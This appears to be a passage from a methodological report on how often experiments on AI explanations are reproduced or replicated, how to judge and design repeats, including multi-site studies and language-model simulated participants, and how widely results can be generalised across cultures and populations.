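In *On the Computational Reproducibility of Human-Computer Interaction*, Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2026) looked for every CHI paper that had shared both its study data and analysis code, then used these to try to reproduce the published results. They fully succeeded for 49% of the papers.

Papers that share both are unusually open, so an outsider could reproduce a much smaller share of all CHI papers. The same is true in the social and behavioural sciences. The figures from *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* in the first section imply that an outsider could precisely reproduce only about 13% of the sampled papers.

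A rerun can fail because a file is missing or a software package has changed, so a failure does not show that the original result is wrong. Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026) had people try to reproduce work in computational social science and found that they succeeded most often and finished fastest in a standardised software environment. Participants also used AI tools to fix problems, often without further help. Such tools may fix many broken scripts, but they cannot recover unshared data.

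Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues compared CHI papers from 2017 and 2022 and found that research transparency had improved most noticeably. But sharing started from a low level, and *Revibing Code from Papers* (2026) cites estimates that only 2% to 3.5% of CHI authors share their code. The 18 early-career researchers interviewed for *Embracing Transparency* named obstacles such as weak incentives, lack of time and training, and worries about privacy and intellectual property. *Transparency of CHI Research Artifacts*, a survey of people who published at CHI in 2018 and 2019, found that some authors also misunderstand the purpose of sharing.

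Asking authors for their data and materials may not help much, judging by Collins's experience. He has read hundreds of experiments on people working with AI and says that fewer than 10% had their data in an open repository. When he emailed authors, about 20% sent the materials within a day and offered to help, but most never replied. The helpful ones were typically in economics, management and business schools, and he says he got no replies from computer science and HCI.

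This is one person's recollection, and Collins does not say how many authors he wrote to. A three-sentence email from a stranger may also get fewer replies than a detailed request from a known research group.

Collins doubts that the field will have a replication crisis like psychology's, because the experiments need custom models and software and too few people will ever repeat them. He expects practitioners to drop whatever does not work. That is plausible for a shopping site, which can compare sales with and without an explanation within days, but less so for a hospital, which may never learn which of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Users' opinions would not reveal the problem either, since the doctors in Kayser's experiment liked the explanations that misled them.

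### Shared and rebuilt software

Repeating a study would take less work if research teams used the same software. *WebXAII* (Leguy, Jean and colleagues, 2025) presents a free web platform for experiments on explanations. A researcher describes the experiment in a configuration file, including the instructions, questionnaires, cases, answer options and any feedback. The platform presents the experiment to participants and records their answers. A second team could load the same file to repeat the study, or change only the explanations.

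WebXAII displays predictions and explanations that researchers computed beforehand, and does not run an AI model. Researchers can therefore repeat a study after the model is no longer available, but the platform does not suit studies in which people converse with an AI. Leguy and colleagues showed that it can handle a real study design by rebuilding the interface of a published study. Testing whether that study's findings hold would require new participants.

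Most older studies did not use shared software. *Revibing Code from Papers* proposes rebuilding research software from the published description when the original code is unavailable.

A rebuilt version can differ from the original in ways that affect the results. Hornbæk, Sander and colleagues (2014), in *Is Once Enough?*, describe an example from touchscreen research. Yatani and colleagues compared Escape, their new technique for selecting small targets, with their own rebuilt version of an older technique called Shift. Escape was faster than the rebuilt Shift, but compared with the published results for the original Shift, it was only marginally better on small targets and somewhat worse on large ones. The rebuilt version may have been slower than the original, or Yatani's participants may have been slower. In an explanation experiment, a rebuilt screen that makes the explanation easier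 to overlook could remove a real effect.

### How rarely researchers repeat experiments

Hornbæk and colleagues searched 891 papers published from 2008 to 2010 in four HCI outlets. Of these, 429 reported experiments with users and numerical data, and 28 of those tested an earlier study's finding again. That is 6.5% of the experiments and 3% of all the papers. Only 3 of the 28 followed the original as closely as possible, while 8 made deliberate changes and 17 used different methods. Of the 23 authors who answered the team's questions, 13 said they had not planned a replication.

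Half of the 28 confirmed the earlier finding, 7 had mixed results and 3 failed. The team could not agree on how to classify the other 4. The small number of failures is not very reassuring, because researchers chose which findings to repeat and may have left some failures unpublished.

In *The State of Replication at IEEE ISMAR and IEEE VR*, Arefin, Biener and colleagues (2025) found 83 replications among 2,167 virtual and augmented reality papers from 2010 to 2024. This is 4% of all the papers and 6.3% of the 1,320 user studies, almost the same as in HCI years earlier. The 61 researchers they surveyed rated the value of replication at 5.5 out of 7 on average, but only 39% had ever done a replication. They blamed a lack of money, time and data, and the difficulty of publishing the results.

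Neither count covers explanation experiments separately.

### Repeats of explanation experiments

Few explanation experiments have a published repeat. The clearest example of one that does is the mushroom task from Haag's meta-analysis. In the original study, *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, 410 online participants went on a virtual mushroom hunt and had to pick only edible mushrooms. An AI app classified each mushroom, and some participants also saw two explanations, a feature attribution and examples.

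In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) ran the task at an art festival in Austria, where 328 visitors walked through an artificial indoor forest with a tablet. As in the online study, people who saw explanations were better at judging which mushrooms were edible and at deciding which to pick. Explanations had also affected trust in the online study, but they had no significant effect on trust or acceptance at the festival.

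The benefit for decisions appeared again despite a large change of setting, which is good evidence that it was not due to chance. The lack of a detected effect on trust is harder to interpret. If the team split the 328 visitors evenly and the true effect on trust was a *g* of 0.2, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time. If there really was no effect, the reason could be the visitors, the forest or the tablet, because all three were new.

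Psychologists often have the same difficulty. Hoffmann, Twardawski and colleagues (2025), in *The Design of Current Replication Studies*, reviewed replications in social and cognitive psychology and found that most either changed several features of the original study at once or reported those features too poorly for readers to tell. The teams usually copied the methods and procedures carefully but often neglected the population and setting.

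The third mushroom experiment, by Humer and colleagues, separately tested the kinds of explanation that the first two had shown together. Examples of similar mushrooms generally improved decisions most, so they may account for much of the gain in the earlier studies.

The table compares the festival study with four other repeats, three of them from earlier sections.

| Original finding | What the repeat changed | Who ran it | Result of the repeat |
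|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations improved mushroom decisions and affected trust | Setting, participants, device | Same team | Better decisions again, no significant effect on trust |
| Anchor rules did not reliably raise accuracy (Alufaisan) | Explanations, AI model, one of two datasets | Overlapping team (Marusich) | Again no reliable change |
| People preferred examples in a proxy task and ingredient lists in real decisions (Buçinca) | Almost nothing | Same team, same paper | Same main results |
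| People corrected an overpriced apartment less with a clear model (Poursabzi-Sangdeh) | Price level, and later the procedure | Same team, same paper | Same with lower prices, no difference when people answered first |
| Evidence for and against each option improved decisions (Le) | Several features | Other researchers | No improvement |

The last row concerns "Evaluative AI", in which a system presents evidence for and against the possible answers. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no gain in performance, unlike the earlier study by Le and colleagues. Its participants engaged only superficially with the evidence. That could explain the different results if Le's participants read more carefully, but it could also be a reason to doubt that the approach would work in practice.

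Some papers test the same hypothesis in two settings. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports one experiment in which factory workers inspected electronic products and another in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. In both experiments, one group saw only the AI's score and the other also saw a heat map. The paper concludes that the explanations improved performance. Hornbæk and colleagues do not count experiments within one paper as replications, because such experiments lack independent scrutiny. Two experiments in different settings still give better evidence of generality than a single experiment would.

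Nobody knows how often explanation experiments fail to replicate. We can't estimate a rate from five cases that happened to be published, and four of the five came from the original team or one that overlaps with it. In psychology, a review by Makel and colleagues, cited by Arefin and colleagues, found that 90% of replications by overlapping teams succeeded. Such teams know details that the original paper leaves out, which helps them repeat the study properly, but they may also repeat its mistakes or be less willing to publish a failure.

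### Judging whether a repeat succeeded

Whether a repeat counts as successful can depend on the test used to judge it. Suppose a team tests 50 people per group and gets a *g* of 0.48 (standard error 0.2), the typical lucky result from the section on sample size. A second team tests 200 people per group and gets 0.10 (standard error 0.1).

| Test | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is the repeat significant in the same direction? | 0.10 is one standard error from zero | No |
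| Is the effect as large? | 0.10 / 0.48 = 21% | No, about a fifth of the size |
| Is the repeat inside the original's prediction interval? | 0.48 ± 1.96 × √(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.04 to 0.92 | Yes |
| Is the effect significant when both studies are pooled? | *g* = 0.18, p = 0.049 | Yes |

The prediction interval here is the range in which the repeat's estimate should fall 95% of the time if both studies measure the same true effect. The interval in the section on meta-analysis was for the true effect in a new setting. In this example the interval is wide because the original study was small, so a repeat's estimate can fall inside it without giving the original claim much support.

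The pooled result is also misleading because it includes the original estimate without correction, although the study may have been published only because that estimate was so large. The best guide is the repeat's own estimate and its 95% interval, from −0.10 to 0.30. The effect is probably small and may be zero.

If the repeat also changes the task or setting, the true effect may differ from the original one. With a *τ* of 0.19, the rough estimate for explanation experiments, the prediction interval widens to between −0.2 and 1.2, so few results would contradict the original. A team that wants its repeat to be able to refute a claim should change as little as possible.

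HCI researchers who repeat a study have tended to look only at whether the result is significant. Of the 28 replications that Hornbæk and colleagues found, only two compared effect sizes with earlier work. In one of the others, Heer and Bostock described their result on how people read graphs as consistent with an earlier study. The effect was significant in both studies, but Hornbæk and colleagues estimate its size at 0.13 in the repeat and 0.79 or 1.58 in the original.

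Many explanation experiments report no effect. Confirming such a result requires a study large enough to rule out an effect that would matter, so two small studies with nonsignificant results do not confirm each other. Suppose a gain of 3 percentage points, or a *g* of 0.3, would matter to a developer. With 50 people per group, the 95% interval for *g* extends about 0.39 on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would not rule out that gain. With 200 per group, it extends about 0.2, so an estimate near zero would rule it out.

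A repeat should usually have many more participants than the original, because published effects tend to be too big. If the second team plans for an effect of 0.24, half the published 0.48, it needs about 270 people per group for 80% power.

An exact repeat of a study can still support the wrong interpretation. An exact repeat of Gaube's X-ray experiment, for example, would again include only correct advice, so it could not show why the arrows helped.

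### What large replication projects found

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* repeated claims from 164 papers. Its success rate ranged from 29% to 75%, depending on which of 13 tests was used. The rate was 49% by statistical significance, about 51% by the prediction interval, and 75% when the original was pooled with the repeat.

The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats. For an experiment with two equal groups, this corresponds to a fall in *g* from about 0.5 to 0.2. For about 40% of papers, the repeat found no significant effect, and for nearly 10% it found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Some of the decline was to be expected because the project selected only positive results. The project covered six disciplines, including psychology and business, so its success rate is not an estimate for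 experiments on AI explanations.

The project made 296 attempts to replicate 274 claims, so most claims had only one repeat. When a single repeat fails, researchers can't easily tell whether the original result was a false positive or the effect exists only among certain people. Multi-site replication, in which many research groups run the same protocol on separate samples, can help distinguish these possibilities.

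The best-known example is Many Labs 2, which Klein and colleagues published in 2018. It repeated 28 findings from psychology with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. About half of the samples took part in each repeat. Fifteen of the findings were significant in the original direction, and the median effect fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the repeats.

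For most findings, the true effects varied little between samples. Only one of the 28 effects had a *τ* above 0.20, and eight had a *τ* near 0.10. Findings with an average near zero were mostly near zero everywhere. If most failures had happened because researchers tested the wrong population, a finding that failed overall should still have appeared clearly at some sites. These results are strong evidence against routinely blaming failed replications on differences between samples.

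Samples may still matter. Eleven of the 28 effects, mostly the larger ones, varied more than chance would explain. Hoffmann and colleagues stress that an earlier Many Labs project also found significant variation in some effects, even though its sites had carefully controlled the materials.

Many Labs 2 also has limits as evidence about explanations. Its tasks did not depend on specialist knowledge, whereas a radiologist can spot a bad explanation of an X-ray that a student cannot. Its sites used the same materials for each finding, so it could not measure how much effects vary between tasks. And a *τ* of 0.10 is slightly larger than the average gain from explanations, which is 0.09. If both figures held, explanations would lower accuracy in nearly one sample in five.

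### Designing a multi-site experiment

Researchers in human-robot interaction have also tried to start multi-site work. A 2024 workshop at the robotics conference RO-MAN, *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research*, aimed to produce a playbook for large replication projects, with participants as co-authors. The organisers said that the size of the field's replication problem was still unknown. They wanted to repeat findings that matter to theory or would gain most from a more diverse sample, because it is easy to run an unnecessary replication. The same rule would be sensible for explanation experiments.

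Suppose a group of laboratories can test 3,840 people in total, half with explanations and half with the AI's advice alone. With *k* sites and *n* people per group at each site, the standard error of the average effect is

√((*τ*² + 2/*n*) / *k*).

The table assumes a *τ* of 0.19.

| Sites | People per site | Standard error of one site's effect | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,840 | 0.03 | 0.193 |
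| 12 | 320 | 0.11 | 0.064 |
| 40 | 96 | 0.20 | 0.044 |

A single huge site would give a very precise estimate of the effect there but a poor estimate of the average across settings. Forty small sites would give the best estimate of the average, although the estimate for each site would be imprecise. Twelve larger sites would be better if the group wanted to know whether explanations help at a particular hospital.

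Even a study with 40 sites would have only about a 53% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.09, and one with 12 sites would have about a 29% chance. With 96 people per site, reaching 80% power would take about 75 sites and 7,200 people. The section on sample size gave 3,880 people for the same effect, but that was for one setting with no variation between sites.

Adding sites also costs money, because each needs a local team and perhaps its own ethics approval or translation. If setting up a site costs *F* and each participant costs *c*, the most economical number of people per site is

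(2/*τ*) × √(*F*/*c*).

With $1,000 per site and $4 per person, this is about 170 people, so 3,840 people would fill about 23 sites.

The *τ* of 0.19 comes from experiments that used different tasks, AI systems and explanations. If every site copied one task, the effects would probably vary less and the average would look more precise, but it would be the average for that task only.

Suppose the effect of explanations has a standard deviation of 0.10 between samples and 0.16 between tasks, for a combined standard deviation of about 0.19. Both are assumptions, although the first is close to what Many Labs 2 found for its moderately variable effects. The table shows how well 40 sites of 96 people would estimate the average effect across all tasks of this kind.

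| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| All 40 sites use the same task | 0.164 |
| Ten tasks, four sites each | 0.062 |
| Every site uses a different task | 0.044 |

If all the sites used one task, they would measure the effect on that task with a standard error of 0.036. That precision would add little support to a claim about explanations in general, because the result would depend heavily on which task the group had picked. Similarly, adding participants could not make up for having only 20 test cases.

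Giving every site its own task produces the most precise average, but researchers then can't separate the effect of a task from the effect of the people at that site. Ten tasks with four sites each would be a good compromise. Having each site run two tasks and randomly assign each person to one would be better still, because it would compare the tasks within the same population. This follows the advice of Hoffmann and colleagues to change one feature while holding the others constant.

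Copying one task is still the right choice when the original finding is in doubt. If three or four sites repeat the Evaluative AI experiment closely and none finds a benefit, there is little point in building ten new tasks to see how widely the benefit extends. Different tasks also need different AI systems and explanations, and a badly made explanation would add variation unrelated to the task.

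### Language models as simulated participants

Simulated participants would make repeats far cheaper. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024) used a language model to imitate 19,447 participants in 45 marketing studies. Each simulated participant had characteristics matching the original sample and saw the original text, images or video. The simulations reproduced 76% of 111 main effects, such as one advertisement working better than another.

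They did much worse on interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. They reproduced 68% of the 133 findings overall, which implies that they reproduced only about 6 of the 22 interactions. Many important questions about explanations concern interactions, such as whether explanations help when the AI is right but harm when it is wrong, or help experts more than novices.

The 76% also measures agreement with published results, some of which may be false. The studies appeared between January 2023 and May 2024, and the model dates from June 2024, so its training data may have included some of them. A newer model might score higher, but its training data would also be more likely to include the results.

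Simulating participants with a language model has another weakness in explanation experiments. Many people skip the explanation or accept the AI's answer to save effort, as Spillner's participants often did. A language model receives the full text every time and does not get bored the way a person does. Researchers could tell it to act carelessly, but then they would be choosing the amount of overreliance they set out to measure.

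Simulated participants are more useful for testing whether a second team has understood the original procedure. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a published study into a program and runs it with simulated people. The tool also flags missing, unclear or conflicting details in the original paper. Twelve researchers each tried it on a study they knew and reviewed 98 flagged issues in total, or about eight per study. A team could ask the original authors about such issues before recruiting anyone.

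## Saying whom a result covers: countries, cultures and claims wider than the sample

Researchers who have run an experiment, and perhaps repeated it, still have to say whom the result covers. If the participants were 200 crowd workers in the United States, the paper can make a claim about those workers, about Americans, or about "users". A wider claim is more useful if true, but it needs more support. Most papers on AI explanations make wide claims with little support.

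### How widely researchers generalise

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 papers from 2012 to July 2022 that tested AI explanations on people. Of these papers, 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size, although the review accepted almost any reason, including a power analysis, a tight budget or the size of earlier studies. In 68.2%, at least one conclusion was about people in general. One team ran only a pilot study but wrote that "users are more interested in solutions to errors" than in why the errors happened.

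Broad claims would be less worrying if they came mainly from large studies. Among the 126 purely quantitative papers, the 99 with broad claims did not have significantly larger samples than the 27 without (p = 0.061). When Peters and Carman left out nine papers that had not yet passed peer review, the difference became significant (p = 0.027). The two results hardly conflict, because the correlation was 0.17 in one analysis and 0.21 in the other. Broad claims are probably slightly more common in larger studies.

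A larger sample does not justify claims about a wider population, because it only gives a more precise answer about the same kind of people. Results from 10,000 American crowd workers are hardly better evidence about Indonesian nurses than results from 1,000.

*Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) examined where participants came from. It used the same literature search and coding scheme and covered 206 papers, so the two reviews must share most of their papers and are not independent evidence. Of the 206 papers, 99 (48.1%) did not report participants' country or region. In 87 of the other 107 (81.3%), all participants came from countries that researchers call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), where only about 12% of the world's people live. The United States appeared in 53 papers, China in 5 and India in 4.

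The table shows how many of the 107 papers contained a broad claim.

| Participants | Papers | With a broad claim |
|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 87 | 63 (72%) |
| Mixed | 11 | 7 (64%) |
| Only non-WEIRD | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| All | 107 | 75 (70%) |

Authors with mixed samples had the best grounds for a broad claim but were no more likely to make one. In 193 of the 206 papers, the authors did not mention that culture might affect how people respond to explanations. Peters and Carman also read 34 literature reviews of such studies. Only one contained a warning against overgeneralising, and they found an overly broad claim in that one too.

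These figures are four years old and leave out research in Chinese and other languages. But *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review of a related field, reports a similar skew towards Western, university-educated participants. It too covered only papers in English.

### What the coding can show

The 68% and 70% figures depend on a strict rule. Peters and Carman classed a paper as "unrestricted" if it made a single broad claim about its results, however many careful claims it also made. Suppose a paper states its results 20 times, and carelessness makes 5% of such statements too broad. About 64% of such papers would contain at least one broad statement. The figures are therefore compatible with a literature in which most individual claims are modest.

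Peters and Carman defend the rule by pointing out that authors revise a paper many times and could have corrected a broad sentence if they did not mean it. This is fairly convincing for a title or abstract, which authors think about carefully and many people read, but less so for one sentence deep in a discussion section. The published percentages do not separate broad claims in titles and abstracts from those in discussion sections.

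The coding also depends on verb tense. Peters and Carman treat the past tense as a restriction, because "participants preferred" describes what happened in one study and "people prefer" describes everyone. One of their suggested corrections only changes "tend to favor" to "tended to favor" in a claim about which kind of explanation human users favor. A developer choosing an explanation for a product would probably do the same thing after reading either version. The change in tense also doesn't affect whether the result applies to the developer's customers, which depends on who they are.

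The line between restricted and unrestricted claims is also unclear in places. Peters and Carman recommend words like "may" and "can" to limit a claim, but one of their examples of an unrestricted claim is that "non-experts can analyze our explanations". Two people outside the project applied the rule to a quarter of the papers, and their agreement with the original coding was substantial (0.66 and 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This shows that different readers can apply the rule in much the same way, but not that the rule picks out bad inferences.

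Peters and Carman accept that a broad claim can be justified. They call a generalisation hasty when it goes beyond the evidence and reasons a paper gives, so a hasty claim may still be true. The figures on missing information are more telling because they depend less on judgements about phrasing. Nearly half of the papers do not report a country. Of the 152 studies that tested only lay people, 107 (70.4%) do not report whether participants had a background in AI or computing. Without these details, readers cannot check whether a broad claim is reasonable.

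### Whether people in different cultures want different explanations

A WEIRD sample is a problem only if other people would respond differently. Peters and Carman argue that they might, based on research into how people explain each other's behaviour. In individualist cultures, such as the United States, people tend to cite someone's beliefs, attitudes or character. They might say that a nurse helps a patient because she wants to. In collectivist cultures, where people see themselves as more closely tied to others, they more often cite roles, norms and circumstances, such as the nurse's role. Psychologists have found this pattern in India, China, Korea and Saudi Arabia.

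Most explanations of AI output refer to something inside the system, and 88.8% of the 206 papers tested such explanations. For example, one learning app told users that it "thinks your current level matches that of this exercise". Peters and Carman suggest instead telling users that the exercise had matched most other users at their level. They infer that people in collectivist cultures may find the usual explanations less satisfying and trust them less. None of the 206 papers tested this.

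The argument has a weak step, because its psychological evidence is about how people explain other people's behaviour. Someone in Seoul who explains a nurse's behaviour by her role may still want to know which inputs decided a loan application. Many AI researchers defend their designs by saying that people expect an AI system to explain itself as a person would, and Peters and Carman are right that these researchers cannot ignore how explanations of behaviour vary across cultures. But if the analogy between people and software is poor, the prediction about collectivist cultures is also doubtful.

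It is also hard to define an internal explanation of an AI system. Peters and Carman count feature attribution as internal because it shows which inputs influenced the model's output. But if a bank's system lists an applicant's low income and two missed payments, that explanation describes the applicant's circumstances, and people who prefer to explain events by circumstances might find it acceptable.

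Other cultural differences that Peters and Carman list would be easier to test. In several studies, East Asian participants sorted objects more by similarity and Western participants more by rules. If that carries over to AI, example-based explanations should do better relative to anchor rules in China or Japan than in the United States. Another study found that Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations of unclear situations and American participants preferred simpler ones. Researchers already know how to build the types of explanation needed to test whether each difference carries over to AI, and an experiment could clearly show that it does not.

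Such an experiment would need well-matched materials. In one of Peters and Carman's own pairs, only the internal explanation states how confident the AI is. If people in one country preferred that version, the reason could be the confidence figure rather than beliefs or roles.

Differences between countries may also not be very large. Many Labs 2 found that most psychological effects varied little between samples from around the world, though few of its tasks resembled judging an AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites research in which attitudes to AI were strongly associated with sex, age and education, and less strongly with national culture. But this research on attitudes concerns what people like or expect, which the experiments by Buçinca's and Kayser's teams showed to be a poor guide to how well they decide.

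### Cross-cultural experiments since 2024

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that there are still few direct cross-cultural studies of what people want from AI. Two recent experiments tested people outside the countries usually studied and varied how much an AI system explained.

Said, Kang and Potinteu, in *The Influence of Content and Explainability*, compared how 297 people in Germany and South Korea judged a chatbot based on GPT-4. They used quotas in each country, so the samples should resemble the two populations better than a group of volunteers would. They varied the topic and how much contextual information the chatbot gave, as one form of explanation. Korean participants trusted the chatbot more than German participants did, had a better experience with it and saw AI more as an opportunity. In the pooled sample, people trusted the chatbot less on disputed topics such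 as migration than on health or entertainment.

Higher trust among Koreans does not show that explanations work differently in Korea. Koreans might trust AI more with or without an explanation, or choose higher numbers on rating scales. To find out, a researcher has to calculate the explanation's effect within each country and compare the two. Said and colleagues report that country, topic and explanation interacted, which suggests that the explanation's effect differed between countries.

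That result needs to be repeated with more participants. If the team split each country's participants evenly between two levels of explanation, each of the four groups had about 74 people. The standard error of the difference between the two countries' effects would then be about 0.23, and the experiment would have 80% power only if the true difference were about 0.65 or more. That is seven times the average effect of explanations on accuracy in Haag's meta-analysis. Splitting the results by topic makes each comparison even less precise.

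The other experiment is a replication in China. The original, Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), presented two cases involving an algorithm, a refused visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud. It tested whether people trusted the decision more when the algorithm was open to inspection (accessibility) and when the decision came with reasons (explainability). Explainability had the clearer effect on trust. *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) found that explainability raised trust in China too, but that accessibility also mattered there. FORRT's atlas of replications therefore lists the outcome as mixed.

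The replication succeeded for explanations, and it is the best evidence so far that an effect of explaining carries over from a Western to a non-Western country. The difference between the countries on accessibility is less certain because, as with Gaube's physicians, one clear effect and one weak one do not establish a difference. The studies were also two years apart. In both countries the effects of transparency depended on the kind of decision, and in China they were larger for decisions where officials had more discretion.

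Neither experiment measured whether explanations helped people decide better, so evidence about accuracy across cultures is still missing.

Comparisons between countries have a further problem, because researchers often have to recruit differently in each. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), an experiment on which ethical principles people want AI systems to follow, recruited 634 people in the United States, Germany and Australia through Prolific and 205 people in China through another platform, Credamo. Any difference between China and the other countries could come from the platforms. Random assignment within each country gives a valid estimate of the effect there, but a difference between countries' effects can still reflect how participants signed up, the translation, or what the payment was worth to them.

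Larger experiments are planned. AEA RCT Registry's *AI, Complexity, and Explanations* describes one with 9,000 people in the United States, Spain and Germany, in which an AI intervenes in choices about lotteries with or without an explanation. If the groups are the same size in each country, about 840 people per country will get an explanation beforehand and 840 will get none, enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between two countries' effects. But all three countries are WEIRD. Worldwide Universities Network (2026) describes a planned online experiment in Asia, Europe, Oceania and North America, using a version of ChatGPT that shows its confidence and its reasons for an answer. The partner universities are in New Zealand, Canada, the Netherlands and Indonesia, and only Indonesia is not a WEIRD country.

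Detecting small cultural differences would take far more people. If explanations had an effect of 0.09 in one country and none in another, detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 15,500 participants. Even then, the result would describe only two countries. They differ in wealth, schooling, language and experience with AI as well as in how people explain behaviour, so attributing the gap to collectivism would require many more countries or a direct measure of collectivism.

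### When a wider claim is justified

No team can test every population, so researchers need arguments for extending a result to people they didn't test. The best argument comes from knowing why an explanation worked, because researchers can then list the conditions the effect depends on and check whether they hold elsewhere.

In the mazes described in the section on tasks, a highlighted path exposed the AI's mistake by running through a wall. For this to work, a person must be able to see the path, understand that it can't cross walls, and care enough about the answer to look. Those conditions should hold in Lagos as well as in London. But the highlighted path may help less where wages are low, because a 50-cent bonus is worth more there and people may check the AI more often even without the path.

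When an explanation works by sounding convincing, extending a result about it to other cultures needs a separate argument. Peters and Carman cite evidence that people in East Asia prefer indirect advice, such as "Drinking water may alleviate headaches", to a direct instruction to drink water. A confident paragraph that persuades Americans might therefore persuade Japanese readers less, and testing it only on Americans gives little basis for a claim about both.

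When the mechanism behind an effect is uncertain, researchers can measure possible moderators, which are characteristics that might change the size of the effect. Ahn and colleagues (2025), for instance, found that how much people valued an explanation depended on both their individual traits and the decision context. If an effect depends on knowledge of AI, and equally knowledgeable people in two countries respond alike, measuring that knowledge is more useful than recording nationality.

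Peters and Carman suggest recording nationality, ethnic background, country of residence, home language and a measure such as individualism, then reporting which best predicts people's responses. This is better than using nationality alone as a stand-in for culture. But testing so many characteristics makes false positives more likely, so a team should preregister the one or two it has theoretical reasons to test and treat the others as exploratory.

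### Reweighting a result

Once researchers have measured a moderator, they can estimate the average effect in a population with a different mix of people. They divide participants into groups and calculate the effect of the explanation in each. The effect in the target population is then

target effect = *w*₁ × *d*₁ + *w*₂ × *d*₂ + …,

where *d* is the effect in a group and *w* is that group's share of the target population. The shares add up to 1.

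Suppose 400 people take part in an experiment, half in the explanation condition and half in the AI-only condition. The researcher recruited around a university, so 300 of them have some training in AI. The hospital that wants to use the result employs very few people with that training.

| | Share of sample | Share of hospital staff | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI training | 75% | 10% | +5 points |
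| Without AI training | 25% | 90% | −1 point |

The average effect in the sample is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × (−1) = 3.5 points. For the hospital's staff, it is 0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × (−1) = −0.4 points. The experiment was sound, and the explanation helped its participants but would probably not help the hospital's staff.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because it relies heavily on the 100 untrained participants. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 1.0 point for the sample average and 1.8 points for the reweighted one. The 95% interval for the hospital runs from about −3.9 to 3.1. The reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from 123 people drawn at random from the hospital's staff. If the researcher had known the target in advance, recruiting 40 people with AI training and 360 without would have kept the standard error at 1.0.

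Now suppose everyone in the experiment had AI training. The target effect is then 0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × *d*, where *d* is the unknown effect on people without training. No statistical method can recover *d* from these data, so the researcher can only show how the target effect depends on it. If *d* might be anywhere from −2 to 5 points, the effect on the hospital's staff is somewhere between −1.3 and 5 points. The explanation helps on average only if *d* is above about −0.6. The hospital could use that figure to decide whether to run a small study of untrained staff before buying anything.

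A researcher who has tested only Americans is in the same position when making a claim about Indonesia. Weighting the Americans to match Indonesians in age and education gives the right answer only if people of the same age and education respond alike in both countries. The weighting provides no evidence for this assumption. The hospital example relies on a similar assumption, because a computing student and a radiologist who has taken an AI course both count as trained.

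Reweighting also adjusts only for differences in who took part, not for a different task, AI system or procedure. If the effect is the same in every group, reweighting changes nothing, since any mix of people gives the same average. A convenience sample is then good enough for estimating the effect, although the researcher needs some evidence that the groups respond alike.

A reader can do this calculation only if the paper reports results separately for each group. Most of the lay-user studies in Peters and Carman's 2023 review could not have reported results by participants' AI training, because they did not record it.

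### A constraints on generality statement

In 2017, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a "constraints on generality" statement, a short passage stating which people, materials and settings the result should apply to, and why. Peters and Carman want AI journals to require one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* likewise asks authors to name the population, task, organisational context and AI system their findings should hold for. It also asks them to state what further evidence they would need before making broader claims.

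The table shows what the hospital from earlier sections could write about its experiment on written explanations, assuming all 80 emergency doctors work in Britain.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| People | The result should hold for other emergency doctors in Britain, whose training and duties are similar. Volunteers may be more interested in AI than their colleagues. It may not hold for radiologists, who can spot more errors unaided, or for patients, who can spot fewer. |
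| Cases | Adult chest X-rays taken at night. The AI was wrong on 30% of those shown, which is more often than in normal use, so doctors at work may be less suspicious of it. |
| AI system | One version of one AI system, with explanations in English from a single prompt. A system that makes more obvious errors could give a different result. |
| Procedure | Doctors saw the AI's finding immediately, received no feedback and knew that no patient would be affected. Real responsibility could make them more careful. |
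| Period | Data from the first half of 2027. The result may change as doctors gain experience with AI. |
| Evidence needed to claim more | A repeat in a country with different medical training and another language, and a trial during real night shifts. |

A statement like this is useful because someone could show it to be wrong. If another team repeats the experiment with emergency doctors elsewhere in Britain and gets a clearly different result, the original researchers cannot blame the sample, because they said in advance that the result should hold for those doctors. If the repeat uses patients and fails, it does not contradict the original claim. Without such a statement, the original researchers can decide after a failed repeat which differences were important.

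Authors may copy a standard sentence, such as "these results may not generalise to other populations", which is true of every experiment and gives a reader nothing to act on. They also have a reason to keep their claims wide, since a narrow claim may look less important to journals and funders. A rule that applies to every paper in a journal would therefore probably work better than asking individual authors to volunteer limits. Reviewers would still have to check that each limit comes with a reason.

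The statement should also affect the wording of the main claim, because many people read only the title and abstract. The main title of Leichtmann's festival study is *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*. The subtitle places the results in a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival, but a shortened citation can omit the subtitle. Here are two ways to rewrite the claim in the main title.

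| Approach | Wording |
|---|---|
| Past tense and "participants" | Explainable artificial intelligence improved participants' decision-making. |
| People, task and reason | Visitors to an Austrian art festival judged more accurately which mushrooms were edible when an AI app explained its classifications. Similar adults should benefit from the same app, since an earlier online experiment found the same effect. Whether explanations help with other decisions needs separate tests. |

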